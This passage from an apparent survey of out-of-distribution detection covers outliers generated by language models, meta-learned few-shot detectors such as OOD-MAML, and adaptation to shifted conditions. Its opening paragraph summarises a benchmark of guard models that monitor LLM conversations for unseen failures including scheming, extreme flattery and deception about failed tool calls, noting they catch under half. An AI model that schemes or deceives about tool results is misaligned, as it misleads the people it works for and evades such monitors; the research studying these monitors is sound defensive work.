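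In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations with machine-written responses. They kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming and deception about failed tool calls. At a low false-alarm rate, guard models alone caught 39% of these new failures on average. Adding two OOD detectors trained without outliers raised this to 45%. One used Mahalanobis distance and the other used perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Feng and colleagues did not try generated outliers, and Abbas and colleagues knew which harms they would test, so it remains open whether generated outliers would help with failures nobody has thought to describe.

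### Ten generated papers in a citation graph

In a text-attributed graph, each node has a text and links to other nodes. The nodes might be scientific papers and the links citations. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to supply outliers for such graphs in two ways:

- The identifier reads 200 unlabelled nodes and answers "none" when a node fits no ID class. The nodes it marks become pseudo-outliers.
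- The generator writes titles and abstracts for new nodes, usually ten per OOD class.

Both versions train the graph classifier with energy margins for ID nodes and outliers, much as Liu and colleagues did for images. On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers about diabetes, a few generated nodes made a large difference:

| Generated nodes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% |
| 3 | 74.0% |
| 5 | 76.7% |
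| 10 | 79.1% |
| 20 | 80.4% |

Ten generated nodes were enough for most of the gain, but the task was unusually favourable. PubMed has only one OOD class, and Xu and colleagues gave the generator its name, so all ten generated papers were about the class the detector had to find. The classifier also had only 40 labelled ID nodes to learn from, so ten more nodes were a substantial addition. Xu and colleagues trained without real OOD nodes, but they used 20 to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

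Two methods that trained on real OOD nodes reached 82.4% and 88.5% on PubMed. The identifier reached 89.9%, even though only 84% of GPT-4o-mini's ID-or-OOD judgements were correct in a separate check. On the other three graphs, the generator improved AUROC by one to two points over the best method that used no outliers.

In *Both Topology and Text Matter*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Xu and colleagues' method had a lower AUROC than GRASP on all six graphs they tested. GRASP spreads OOD scores along the graph's links and uses no language model. On PubMed, GRASP reached 88.1%, compared with 66.3% in the earlier study, so the original gain may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

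Language-model outliers still helped when Zhu and colleagues checked the model's answers for agreement. Their method groups similar nodes, asks a language model about a few central nodes in each group, and uses them as outliers only if the most common answers include no ID class. Adding the method to the graph detector GRASP raised AUROC by two to seven points. With another graph detector on the Cora citation graph, most of the gain came from the filtering within groups. AUROC was 89.8% without the method, 90.4% with the method but no filtering, and 95.2% with both.

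### A test on real requests

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested whether generated outliers prepare a detector for real user requests. They built an off-topic filter for a bank's chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They trained a small language model on 250 real on-topic requests and 250 generated off-topic ones. The test set contained only real requests, which people had labelled as safe (154) or unsafe (46).

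One method uses a language model to generate requests and improves its prompt over several rounds. A second model compares a real request with a generated one, guesses which is real and explains why. A third model then rewrites the prompt to remove the signs that gave the generated requests away.

The resulting filter had an accuracy of 76%, slightly below the 77% that comes from accepting every request. But its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.66, compared with about 0.44 for accepting everything. A filter trained on requests generated in a single pass reached only 0.45, so training on them barely helped with real requests.

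Lakara and colleagues did not train a version on real off-topic requests, so the weak result could be due to the generated text, the small training set or the difficulty of the task.

### Calls, prompts and blind spots

Generating outliers takes many calls to a language model. If a third of Abbas and colleagues' 6,000 training texts were outliers, generating them five per call would take at least 400 calls, before any filtering. Collected text, such as the web pages that Hofmann and colleagues used, doesn't need these calls. On the Cora dataset, Zhu and colleagues measured 70 seconds of language-related computation for their own method and 324 seconds for Xu and colleagues'. A third method, which generates new nodes and also fine-tunes a local language model, took 5,400 seconds.

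Prompts take human effort too. Abbas and colleagues wrote separate prompts for eight topics. Lakara and colleagues tried to automate more of the work by also rewriting the prompt of the model that compares requests, but that model shifted from assessing style to assessing harmfulness, so they had to keep its prompt fixed.

Someone also has to check that the outliers are varied and don't belong to an ID class. Abbas and colleagues print three synthetic mathematics questions, and two of them ask how long two people need to finish a job together, as does one of the five examples in the prompt. Such repetition can matter. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found that the measured diversity of synthetic mathematics problems correlated with the performance of models trained on them.

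Some gaps in the outliers come from the model that generates them. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) summarises earlier findings that generated text can amplify biases and differ from human language, and that repeated training on it can make models lose rare events. The outliers may therefore lack unusual requests that a detector needs to catch. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), which trained an off-topic detector entirely on generated data, warns that such data may not represent real behaviour, especially in multilingual use.

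The examples in a prompt can narrow the output further. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) showed ID images to a multimodal model, but the outliers the model proposed were too similar to those images to help with far-OOD inputs. For far-OOD cases, the paper first had the model suggest outliers from text alone, then showed it generated pictures of them.

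## Meta-learning a detector from a few examples per class

A detector for a fixed list of classes usually learns from hundreds or thousands of examples of each class, but a factory that starts making a new product may have only five examples of it. Meta-learning does most of the training beforehand, on other classes with plenty of labelled data. In each round of this training, the network learns to separate a few of these classes from the rest.

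### Building practice tasks

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, built practice tasks from miniImageNet, which has 600 small photographs of each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on 64 of the classes and tested on 20 others. Their method, PEELER, repeats four steps:

1. It draws ten training classes at random. Five play ID and five play OOD.
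2. It gives the network a few labelled images of the ID classes only, known as the support set.
3. It tests the network on new images from all ten classes, known as the query set.
4. It updates the network to classify the ID queries correctly and to spread its probability evenly on the OOD queries, much as outlier exposure does.

The ID and OOD classes change with every task. Dogs may be ID in one task and OOD in the next, so the network can't succeed by memorising which classes to reject. It has to compare each query with the support set. There are about 38 trillion ways to pick five ID and five OOD classes from 64, but all of these tasks draw on the same 64 classes, so they are less varied than they seem.

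Training on the OOD queries raised AUROC on new classes from 66.5% to 69.9% with five examples per class, and from 58.7% to 61.7% with one. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The number of classes treated as OOD in each task made little difference.

*Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (2021) argues that the classes used as OOD examples during training may not represent the unfamiliar classes a detector meets later. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, found evidence of this problem in videos of human actions. One technique they tested learns an additional "garbage" class from the OOD videos used in training. On the dataset UCF101, with five examples per class, it lowered AUROC from 98.0% to 81.9%. They suspect that the network memorised the scenery in those videos.

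Another technique did better by computing the difference between a query's features and those of the closest ID class, and training a small network to judge from this difference whether the two match. AUROC rose to 98.9% on UCF101, and from 81.8% to 87.9% on HMDB51, another dataset of human actions. Learning to recognize a mismatch evidently carries over to new classes better than learning to recognize the practice outliers.

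### The inner and outer loops of MAML

PEELER adapts to a new task by averaging the features of each class's examples and leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adapts the weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine designed MAML for any model that learns by gradient descent (*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, 2017).

The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the examples of task i:

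θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on new examples from the same task, and uses the sum over several tasks to improve the starting point:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer update differentiates with respect to θ, so the gradient has to pass back through the inner step. This involves second derivatives and requires an additional backward pass.

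A model with a single weight shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose two tasks have losses θ² and ¼(θ − 10)². Training on both at once would settle at θ = 2, where their sum is lowest. But with α = 0.5, one inner step solves the first task from any starting point, because θ − 0.5 × 2θ = 0. On the second task, one step from θ = 2 reaches only 4, which leaves a loss of 9. MAML therefore settles at θ = 10, where both losses are zero after one step, even though the first task's loss there is 100 before adaptation.

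### Why a single class yields a detector that accepts everything

*OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) applies MAML to OOD detection. Each practice task treats one class as ID. The inner loop adapts the detector using five images of this class, all labelled 1. The outer loop then scores the adapted detector on 25 new images of the class and 25 images of other classes.

If f(x) is the estimated probability that image x is ID, the obvious inner loss for K examples is

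L_in = −(1/K) Σₖ log f(xₖ)

Suppose the detector gives all five images a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. A gradient step can lower the loss by raising the constant term in the network's last layer, but this raises the probability for every input. No term in the loss penalizes this, so a detector that outputs 1 for everything reaches the minimum loss of zero.

This argument applies only to the inner loop. The outer loop includes OOD images, so it could in principle find starting weights from which a one-class update remains selective. Roy, Mili and Boker (2026) take this approach to network security in *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*. Their inner loop only raises confidence on normal traffic, and their outer loop corrects the decision boundary with 5 to 50 real examples of each of several attack types. Jeong and Kim instead put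 counterexamples into the inner loop.

### Fake samples that move towards the new class

The counterexamples in OOD-MAML are M fake images, with M set to 3 or 5, whose pixel values are learned parameters. Every task starts with the same fakes, all labelled 0. They add a second term to the inner loss:

L_out = −(1/M) Σₘ log(1 − f(x̃ₘ))

A detector that accepts everything now has a very high loss, because it accepts the fakes too. Adaptation to a new class takes three steps:

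1. Starting from θ, one gradient step on the real images and the fakes produces a rough detector with weights θ₁.
2. Each fake moves in the direction that makes the rough detector more likely to accept it: x̃′ = x̃ + b ⊙ sign(∇L_out). The sign gives the direction for each pixel, and the learned vector b sets how far each pixel moves.
3. The method returns to θ and takes a new step, using the gradient at θ₁ for the real images, the original fakes and the moved fakes together. This produces the final detector.

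The outer loop then updates the starting weights, the original fakes and the distances b, using the detector's errors on the 50 query images.

The second step is adversarial because it moves the fakes to where the rough detector is more likely to mistake them for ID. If the rough detector gives a fake a 10% probability of being ID, the penalty is only 0.11. If moving the fake raises that probability to 60%, the penalty rises to 0.92, and the fake has much more influence on the next step. The original fakes are the same for every class, so the detector can learn only a general idea of "not ID" from them, whereas the moved fakes depend on the class at hand.

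Jeong and Kim illustrate this with a detector for sunflowers. After adapting with only the original fakes, it gave one photograph of a motorcycle a 98.7% probability of being a sunflower. Adding the moved fakes reduced this to 26.7%. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the moved fakes lay close to the sunflowers, while the original ones were far away and left the boundary loose. When motorcycles were the ID class instead, the fakes moved towards the motorcycles.

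### One detector per class

For a task with N classes, OOD-MAML adapts N copies of the network, one for each class, and runs every input through all of them. If every copy gives a probability below the threshold λ, the method rejects the input as OOD. Otherwise, it assigns the class with the highest probability. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.10, 0.85, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, the method assigns the second class. If the second probability were 0.40 instead, the method would reject the input.

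The number of classes can therefore change without new meta-training, and can even be one. A softmax classifier with a single class can't reject anything, because its only probability is exp(f₁)/exp(f₁) = 1. *One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) makes this point about PEELER and similar methods, and reports that adding one-class detectors to PEELER improved its detection without affecting its classification accuracy.

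OOD-MAML classified new images about as accurately as ordinary MAML. With five classes and five examples of each, its accuracy on miniImageNet was 60.4%, compared with 59.3% for MAML. OOD-MAML's accuracy was 63.2% with three classes and 58.2% with seven.

The false acceptance rate rises with the number of classes, because an OOD input is accepted if any one detector accepts it. If each detector wrongly accepts 10% of OOD inputs and their errors are independent, five detectors together accept 41% and twenty accept 88%. Real errors are probably correlated, which would make the total smaller, but a threshold chosen for one detector is still too lenient when many are combined.

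### What happened to the 95% threshold

Jeong and Kim tested OOD-MAML on 1,000 tasks from each of three datasets, with five classes per task and five examples per class. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, CIFAR-FS is a version of CIFAR-100 for learning from few examples, and miniImageNet contains photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, OOD-MAML rejected 99% of OOD inputs on Omniglot, 55% on CIFAR-FS and 68% on miniImageNet. If it had actually accepted 95% of ID inputs, its FPR95 would have been 1%, 45% and 32%.

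The published figures make it possible to check this. Each test set had 25 ID and 25 OOD images, so detection accuracy is the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images rejected. Rearranging gives

ID acceptance = 2 × detection accuracy − OOD rejection

On miniImageNet, this is 2 × 62.07% − 67.70% = 56.4%. The same calculation for the other datasets, and for a threshold meant to accept 98%, gives:

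| Dataset | Intended ID acceptance | Actual ID acceptance | OOD rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| CIFAR-FS | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| miniImageNet | 95% | 56% | 68% |
| Omniglot | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-FS | 98% | 89% | 43% |
| miniImageNet | 98% | 73% | 49% |

At the 95% setting, OOD-MAML rejected 44% of the ID images on miniImageNet, nearly nine times the intended 5%. This explains why it seemed to do better there than on CIFAR-FS, since a detector that rejected 44% of all inputs at random would also reject 44% of OOD inputs. The classification accuracy of 60.4% is higher than the 56% acceptance rate, so it must include images that the detector would have rejected. At this threshold, OOD-MAML can have both accepted and correctly classified at most 56% of the ID images.

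The threshold came from 1,000 practice tasks that used the training classes. The network probably recognised these classes more readily than new ones, so a threshold that accepted 95% of their examples was too strict for the test classes. Omniglot has hundreds of characters made of similar strokes, which may be why the threshold still worked there. Setting the threshold on validation classes, which the network has not trained on, should give a more realistic value. It would still be an average over tasks, and a new task could be much easier or harder.

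Someone with only five examples from each of five classes can do little to correct the threshold, because OOD-MAML needs all 25 images for adaptation. Even if all 25 were available for calibration, each image would change the measured acceptance rate by four percentage points.

The mismatch also affects the comparison with other methods. ODIN, applied to a MAML classifier, rejected only 12% of OOD inputs on miniImageNet but accepted about 90% of ID inputs, so much of the gap in rejection comes from the different acceptance rates. Detection accuracy is a fairer measure because it counts both kinds of error. It was 62.1% for OOD-MAML and 54.9% for the best competing method at the 95% setting, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the competing results are doubtful, because the same check gives ODIN an impossible ID acceptance of 105% on Omniglot. Its two figures either contain an error or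 come from different test conditions.

In Berti and colleagues' results, too, a detector ranked inputs well but used a poor cut-off. With one of their two video models on UCF101, the detector that learned from feature differences had an AUROC of 93.6%, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 its accuracy on equal numbers of known and unknown actions was only 63.5%. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 86%.

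### Fitting a density instead of changing the weights

Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, keep the network fixed when it meets a new task. The network turns each example into a vector z, and the method adapts only a set of Gaussians in this space, one for each ID class. Each Gaussian has a weight γₖ, a mean μₖ and its own covariance matrix Σₖ. The OOD score is the negative logarithm of their combined density:

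S(x) = −log Σₖ γₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

The inner loop needs no gradient steps, because simple formulas give the best-fitting Gaussians. The mean is the average of the class's nₖ support vectors, and the covariance is

Σₖ = (1/nₖ) [Σᵢ (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ + βI]

The sum over i covers the examples of class k, and I is the identity matrix. Five examples can differ from their mean in at most four independent directions, so without the added term βI, the covariance matrix would have no inverse in a space of more than four dimensions. Meta-learning sets β along with the network's weights.

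The method needs no fake samples to keep the detector from accepting everything. It fits Gaussians to ID examples alone, and because the total probability under a Gaussian is always one, a high density near the examples forces a low density elsewhere.

The outer loop does use OOD data, which it takes from other practice tasks. It trains the network to raise AUROC directly. Exact AUROC counts each OOD–ID pair as either right or wrong, so a small change in the scores usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Iwata and Kumagai replace the count with a smooth function of the difference in scores:

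σ(S(x_OOD) − S(x_ID))

A pair that is in the right order by 2 contributes 0.88, and one in the wrong order by 1 contributes 0.27.

They tested the method on four image datasets and two text datasets, using five classes with five examples per class. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), which have only ten classes each, they meta-trained on miniImageNet and used each dataset as OOD data for the other. The single-Gaussian method in the table also meta-learns its network, but ignores class labels and fits one Gaussian to all 25 examples.

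| ID data | Gaussian per class, AUROC | Single Gaussian, AUROC | OOD-MAML, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| miniImageNet | 67.3% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.9% | 62.6% | 66.9% |
| House numbers | 98.9% | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Patents | 87.3% | 87.8% | 81.0% |
| Web pages | 82.8% | 82.8% | 76.7% |

The density method clearly beat OOD-MAML on house numbers and text, tied with it on miniImageNet and did worse on CIFAR-10. OOD-MAML also took nearly three times as long to train. Iwata and Kumagai attribute their method's results to the separate covariance for each class, but the single Gaussian scored within a point of their method on every dataset except miniImageNet. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the space that the network learns.

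The choice of outer objective involves a trade-off between detection and classification. When Iwata and Kumagai trained the same model for classification instead of detection, AUROC on miniImageNet fell from 67.3% to 62.1%, but classification accuracy rose from 55.5% to 60.2%.

The two tests that swap CIFAR-10 and house numbers also show whether a detector uses its examples. If a score ignores the support set, swapping the ID and OOD data reverses the correct order of every pair, so the two AUROC values must add up to about 100%. One comparison method, which combined ODIN with class averages in feature space, scored 79.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID and 19.9% with house numbers as ID, for a total of 99.8%. It apparently treated house numbers as OOD even when its examples were house numbers. The totals were 132.5% for OOD-MAML and 160.8% for the density method, so both used the examples, although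 neither did well on every test.

### The labelled classes behind the few examples

Only the new task has few examples; meta-training uses many more. The 64 training classes of miniImageNet contain 38,400 labelled photographs, and Iwata and Kumagai trained on nearly 580 Omniglot characters. They found that AUROC on new characters rose as they added training classes. More images of the same classes would not provide the same variety of boundaries to learn from.

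The practice classes also have to be related to the target. Iwata and Kumagai give the example of a new factory that has few records of failures but can learn from older factories. Their method requires all these records to have the same format and the failures to be labelled. Practice tasks that vary only the classes do little to prepare a detector for drifting data.

An organisation with that many labelled images could use them as collected outliers and train an ordinary classifier with outlier exposure. Meta-learning makes more sense when the ID classes change often or when new classes have too few examples for ordinary training.

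### Synthetic practice and ready-made features

For tables of numbers, a computer can generate the practice tasks, which removes the need for labelled real data. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called OUTFORMER entirely on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. Given a new table, OUTFORMER takes the table's ordinary rows as context and estimates whether each new row is an outlier. It adapts without inner gradient steps, so its weights don't change.

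OUTFORMER had the best average rank (4.02) of 12 methods on ADBench, a collection of real outlier detection datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance, a much simpler method, had an average rank of 5.05. OUTFORMER did better than nearest neighbours on 49% of the datasets and worse on 32%. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, the p-values were 0.06 against nearest neighbours and 0.12 against the runner-up, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, although they describe OUTFORMER's lead over all the other methods as significant.

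Synthetic training data has to cover the right kinds of data. A model trained on one family of synthetic tables had an AUROC of 99.4% on new tables from that family but only 74.8% on tables from Gaussian mixtures. Training on all the families together gave 89.8% on ADBench, below the 92.0% from Gaussian mixtures alone. The added variety helped only when the training procedure kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that stage, which raised the result to 92.6%.

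For photographs, a large pre-trained network can take the place of practice tasks. Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, use frozen features from CLIP and between one and 16 images per class. They fit a Gaussian process to each class, a model that predicts a value for every input along with its uncertainty. All the training images have a target of 1, just as in OOD-MAML's one-class problem, but the prediction falls back to 0 far from the examples. With a single image, the prediction at distance d is

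exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length that the method chooses for each class. The prediction is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, so the model rejects distant inputs without fake samples or meta-training. The method also fits a Gaussian process to text descriptions of each class, and the text has a weight of 85% in the combined prediction. Its results therefore depend heavily on how well CLIP already knows the class names. Saito and colleagues found that the method consistently improved detection on ImageNet when they combined it with methods that learn prompts for CLIP.

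CLIP is less suitable for specialised data such as hyperspectral images, which record up to hundreds of wavelengths for each pixel. An earlier detector for such images, OCN, used practice tasks in which some of the known types of land cover were treated as OOD. *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (Pereira, dos Santos and Najman, 2026) replaced these tasks with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The method learns features from all the pixels of the target image, then spreads the labels of a few known pixels to similar neighbours. On three datasets, it matched or beat methods with fully supervised training. But the pixels it learns from include unlabelled examples of the unknown types of land cover, an advantage that a detector for a live stream of inputs would not have.

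## Meta-learning for conditions not seen in training

A detector on a car has to handle images of the same classes taken in fog, at night and through a dirty lens. If trucks were a training class and moose were not, it should accept a truck in fog but still flag a moose in fog.

Post-hoc detectors often fail under such covariate shifts. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports tests on ImageNet in which noise, blur, weather effects and compression altered both the ID and the OOD images. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 86.9% to 72.8%. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 75.9% to 37.8%, which means OOD images usually scored as more familiar than ID ones. The nearest-neighbour score relies on stored features from clean images, so the comparison becomes unreliable when every new image is corrupted. A threshold set on clean images would cause further errors that AUROC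 doesn't measure.

Meta-learning offers two remedies. It can train a network whose features change little with the conditions, or one that adapts quickly when they do.

### MADOD: practice tasks in several styles

*MADOD* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2024) takes the first approach. It trains on several domains, which are collections that show the same classes in different styles. For example, the PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. MADOD might train on the first three and then be used on sketches.

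Each practice task mixes images from all the training domains:

1. MADOD picks one ID class at random to serve as pseudo-outliers. The other classes stay ID.
2. In the inner loop, it updates only the final classification layer, using five images per ID class.
3. In the outer loop, it tests the result on new ID images and on the pseudo-outliers. It then updates the whole network to classify the ID images correctly and to separate the two groups by energy, with the same two margins as Liu and colleagues.
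4. After the last task, it freezes the features and retrains the final layer on all the ID classes, including those that had served as pseudo-outliers.

If elephants are the pseudo-outliers in one task, that task includes photographed, painted and cartoon elephants alongside dogs in the same three styles. The network can't recognise the outliers by style, so it has to rely on what the images show.

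The inner loop also penalises the network if its predictions change with an image's style. A separate image-translation network splits each picture into content and style, then redraws the content in a random new style. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the two versions. If the network gives a photograph 90% for "dog" and 10% for "horse", and the redrawn version 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

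MADOD needs no collected outliers or images from the new domain, and it doesn't adapt during use. But someone has to label images of every class in several domains and train the image-translation network. A factory with pictures from only one camera could not build the meta-learning tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested MADOD on four datasets, including VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. In each test, they held out one domain for testing and treated one class as truly OOD.

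| Dataset | Best other method, AUROC | MADOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| PACS | 81.1% | 88.7% |
| VLCS | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 56.7% | 60.7% |

MADOD had the highest ID accuracy of any method on the first two datasets and was close to the best on the others. But its detection gains depend on which OOD score is used. The PACS figure comes from DDU, which measures density in feature space. With softmax confidence and energy, MADOD reached only 81.2% and 81.8%, hardly more than the best other method. On the coloured digits, its lead of 2.3 points is smaller than the standard error of either result.

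Much of the benefit seems to come from the redrawn images. Removing the style penalty lowered AUROC on PACS from 83.9% to 72.7%, averaged over the three scores. MBDG, an earlier method that uses redrawn images but no practice tasks, reached 78.5% with its best score, so the tasks and the energy margins probably help too.

The abstract also claims gains of 8.48% to 20.81% in AUPR, which is sensitive to false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Wang and colleagues report a gain of only 4.97 points for VLCS.

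### Meta OOD Learning: adapting to each new condition

*Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. Its method, MOL, starts with labelled images taken under the original conditions and also needs unlabelled ID images from a sequence of gradually changing conditions, such as thickening fog.

The network has three parts: a feature extractor, a small adapter and a classifier. Each round of training resets the adapter and the classifier to random values, selects ten conditions from the sequence and works through them in order. For each condition, MOL does the following:

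1. It runs the labelled original images and the unlabelled new ones through the network, and measures the gap between the two sets of outputs.
2. It samples pseudo-outliers from the adapted features in the same way as VOS. Only the original images have class labels, so the Gaussians describe those images as processed by the current adapter.
3. It updates the adapter and the classifier, but not the feature extractor.

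The gap in the first step is the maximum mean discrepancy. For outputs a₁ to aₙ from the original images and b₁ to bₘ from the new ones, it is

d = ‖(1/n) Σᵢ φ(aᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(bⱼ)‖

If φ left the outputs unchanged, d would be the distance between the two averages. MOL uses functions φ that also capture the spread and shape of each set, so d reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The loss for condition t is

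L_t = L_class + d² + λ · L_out

L_class is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled images. L_out trains the energy score to treat the pseudo-outliers as OOD and the new images as ID. The weight λ on L_out was 0.015 for digits and 0.1 for photographs.

After the tenth condition, the outer update changes the feature extractor and leaves the adapter and classifier fixed. Its loss contains the same kinds of terms, computed with further images from the ten conditions, plus the largest gap between any two consecutive conditions, which encourages features that change gradually. Unlike MAML, which improves the starting point of the weights it later adapts, MOL improves the features that those weights receive.

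In use, the feature extractor stays frozen. For each new condition, MOL updates the adapter and the classifier using 100 unlabelled images. This step also needs the labelled original images, so a device in the field has to store them or have access to them.

### Results on rotated digits and damaged photographs

Wu and colleagues ran 114 detection tasks based on three ID datasets. For handwritten digits, MOL trained on rotations of up to 60° and then had to adapt to rotations from 120° to 174°, in steps of 6°. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the conditions were types of image damage that grew more severe and then faded. MOL trained on seven types and then had to adapt to seven others, including fog, frost and JPEG compression. The OOD images underwent the same changes as the ID images.

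They compared MOL with nine detectors, including softmax confidence, energy, nearest neighbours and VOS. They ran all nine without adaptation. Where possible, they also ran them with MOL's adaptation procedure but without the pseudo-outliers, or trained them with a standard method for aligning two domains.

| ID data | Energy without adaptation, AUROC | Best other adapted method, AUROC | MOL, AUROC | MOL, FPR95 | ID accuracy without adaptation | ID accuracy with MOL |
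|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 95.1% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 11.5% | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 85.9% | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 88.9% | 27.8% | 57.4% |

MOL helped classification far more than detection. On damaged CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by more than 25 points, but the detector still accepted 86% of OOD images at the usual threshold. A good part of the detection gain is explained by simple adaptation, which raised the AUROC of LogitNorm, a method that trains with normalised logits, from 59.1% to 66.4%. MOL scored only 4.2 points higher.

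On the digits, by contrast, detection was nearly perfect, but the classifier got almost two-thirds of the ID images wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a 6 turned by 174° looks like a 9.

Pseudo-outliers improved detection, lowering FPR95 from 34.9% to 13.9% with rotated letters as the OOD data. Wu and colleagues normally introduced them two-thirds of the way through training. Introducing them after one-third lowered FPR95 further, to 7.4%, but also lowered ID accuracy from 35.6% to 28.7%.

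Aligning two domains can also make detection worse. On the rotated digits, the standard alignment method lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 95.1% to 70.9%, even though all the images used for adaptation were in-distribution.

### When OOD inputs enter the adaptation data

Wu and colleagues define their task so that all the adaptation images are ID. The images don't need class labels, but someone has to check that they all belong to known classes. A factory could do this by running known parts past the camera whenever the lighting changes, but a car that drives into fog can't stop to collect 100 checked photographs.

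The detector could select the adaptation images itself, but it is least reliable when conditions have changed. Suppose 10% of the incoming images are OOD. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images and 85.9% of OOD images, as MOL does on damaged CIFAR-10, would reduce the OOD share of the adaptation data only from 10% to 9.1%.

OOD images would affect two terms of MOL's loss. L_out counts every new image as ID, so it would directly train the detector to accept OOD images. The alignment term would have a similar effect, because the gap stays above zero until the network merges any separate cluster of OOD outputs with the ID outputs.

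Even a clean sample can distort the alignment if its mix of classes differs from the training set's. For example, a hundred pictures from a motorway may contain mostly cars and trucks. Matching the model's outputs on them to its outputs on a balanced training set would push some of the cars and trucks towards other classes.

Research on test-time adaptation, which updates a model with the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, gives some idea of how much harm contamination does. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that many of these methods assume every input belongs to a known class. SAR and EATA, two common methods, train the network to be more confident about the inputs it receives. When an input is OOD, this is the opposite of outlier exposure, which trains the network to be less confident about such inputs.

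Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, tested such methods on severely damaged ImageNet images. One test used only ID images, and in another, half the images came from six OOD datasets and had the same damage. The detector used the energy score.

| Method | ID accuracy, all images ID | ID accuracy, half OOD | AUROC, half OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8% | 49.8% | 68.0% |
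| SAR | 58.3% | 50.2% | 55.2% |
| EATA | 59.5% | 45.5% | 62.6% |
| EATA with UniEnt | 59.4% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| TALOR | 55.9% | 55.9% | 83.5% |

With OOD images in the stream, SAR lost nearly all its gain in accuracy. EATA became less accurate than the unadapted model, and its accuracy fell to 17.7% when the OOD images were textures. Both methods were also worse at detection than the unadapted model. UniEnt, an extension designed for mixed streams, prevented most of this damage.

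A stream that is half OOD is an extreme case. Yang and colleagues also tuned each method on only one combination of data and then kept those settings, so careful tuning might have prevented the collapse on textures. The results suggest that methods with no protection against OOD inputs need clean adaptation data, but they don't show how MOL itself would respond to such a stream.

### Correcting features without retraining

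Yang and colleagues' method, TALOR, leaves all the network's weights unchanged and corrects the features just before the final layer. This layer responds strongly to some directions in feature space and weakly to others. Damage to an image changes its features along both kinds of direction, but only the changes along the strong directions have much effect on the logits. TALOR can therefore use the changes along the weak directions to measure the damage.

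For each batch, TALOR takes four steps:

1. It divides every feature vector into a strong part a and a weak part u.
2. It estimates from the length of u how likely each image is to be ID or OOD.
3. For each of the two groups, it computes the averages μₐ and μᵤ and fits a linear rule R that predicts a from u. It smooths these estimates over successive batches.
4. It subtracts the predicted drift from the strong part and passes the corrected features to the final layer.

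The correction for one group is

ã = a − [μₐ + Rᵀ(u − μᵤ)]

In one dimension, suppose a is 0.5, μₐ is 0.2, u is 0.1 above its average and R is 2. The estimated drift is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the corrected value is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. When an image could belong to either group, TALOR averages the two drifts, weighting each by the probability of its group.

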